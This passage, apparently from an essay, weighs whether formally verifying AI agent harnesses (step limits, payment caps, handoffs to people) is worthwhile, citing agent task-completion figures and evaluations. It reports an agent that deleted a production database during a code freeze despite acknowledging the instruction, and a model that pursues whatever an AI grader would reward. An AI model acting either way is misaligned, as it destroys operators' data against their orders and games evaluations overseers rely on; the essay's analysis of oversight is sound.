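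Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting helps only with one fixed, finite system. No algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, and checking even one may be intractable. The limit on certifying all configurations matters little to a shop with a single refund desk, but it matters more if an agent can rewrite itself, because every rewrite creates another system to check. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for some forms of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve a given property.

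The paper goes too far in concluding that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. A program that answers every question with the same number, and raises that number by one each day, never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it always answers. An agent that can rewrite its prompts and tools but cannot touch the harness's counter also keeps the same step limit after every rewrite. The counter can stop the agent without understanding it, which counts against the paper's argument that only a general AI could supervise another.

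Building systems that halt is therefore good advice for individual runs, and an agent with a standing duty can follow it by working in shifts that each end. Halting does not make a system aligned, as Melo and colleagues concede, nor does it ensure that the work is good.

### What the formula hides in current figures

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without help have risen quickly.

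| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If a harness handed every failed task to a researcher who accepted it, the formula "done or accepted by a person" would hold in all four cells of the table. But out of 100 tasks of two to four hours, researchers would have received 77 in March and 54 in October. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. OpenAI puts the success rate at 35% for launching training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

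The improvement may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A harness would also miss some failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

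Epoch AI, a research group, holds models to the standard it expects of its own employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes its first round, which gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities.

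If a gate applied this standard and rejected all the work, every task would go to a person, and the guarantee would hold even though the agent had finished nothing. A gate that checked only for a finished file might pass all the work, and the guarantee would still hold. Epoch could not learn from either result how much of the work it could use, which the 65% figure begins to measure.

### Whether the harness is worth verifying

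One view is that verifying the harness is worthwhile because it bounds the damage, however badly the model behaves. The proof also remains valid after a switch to a new model, provided the harness stays the same. Runaway loops can be expensive. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an incident from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production, but nothing in the software enforced it. A harness that refused such commands would have prevented the deletion without improving the model's judgement.

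The opposing view is that such proofs verify what matters least. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. Proofs about timeouts and queues don't address these problems. A team with a month to spare might learn more by testing the model on the team's own tasks, and a certificate for the harness could give managers unjustified confidence in the agent's work.

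Which view is right depends largely on whether the agent can cause harm only through actions the harness controls. A refund agent can lose money only by calling the payment tool. If the harness limits payments to €5,000 a day, the agent can't pay out more than that, whatever the model outputs. The report on returned shoes causes harm when a manager believes it and drops the wrong supplier. Limiting tool calls can't cap that loss, so here the sceptics are mostly right, and the effort should go into checking the report.

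The sceptics' own evidence also supports some verification of the handoff to a person. If agents fail at about half of their tasks, the handoff is used constantly, and a mistake in it affects far more work than it would if agents rarely failed. But a harness can hand over a failed task only if something detects the failure, and in open-ended work that often means a person has to read the result.
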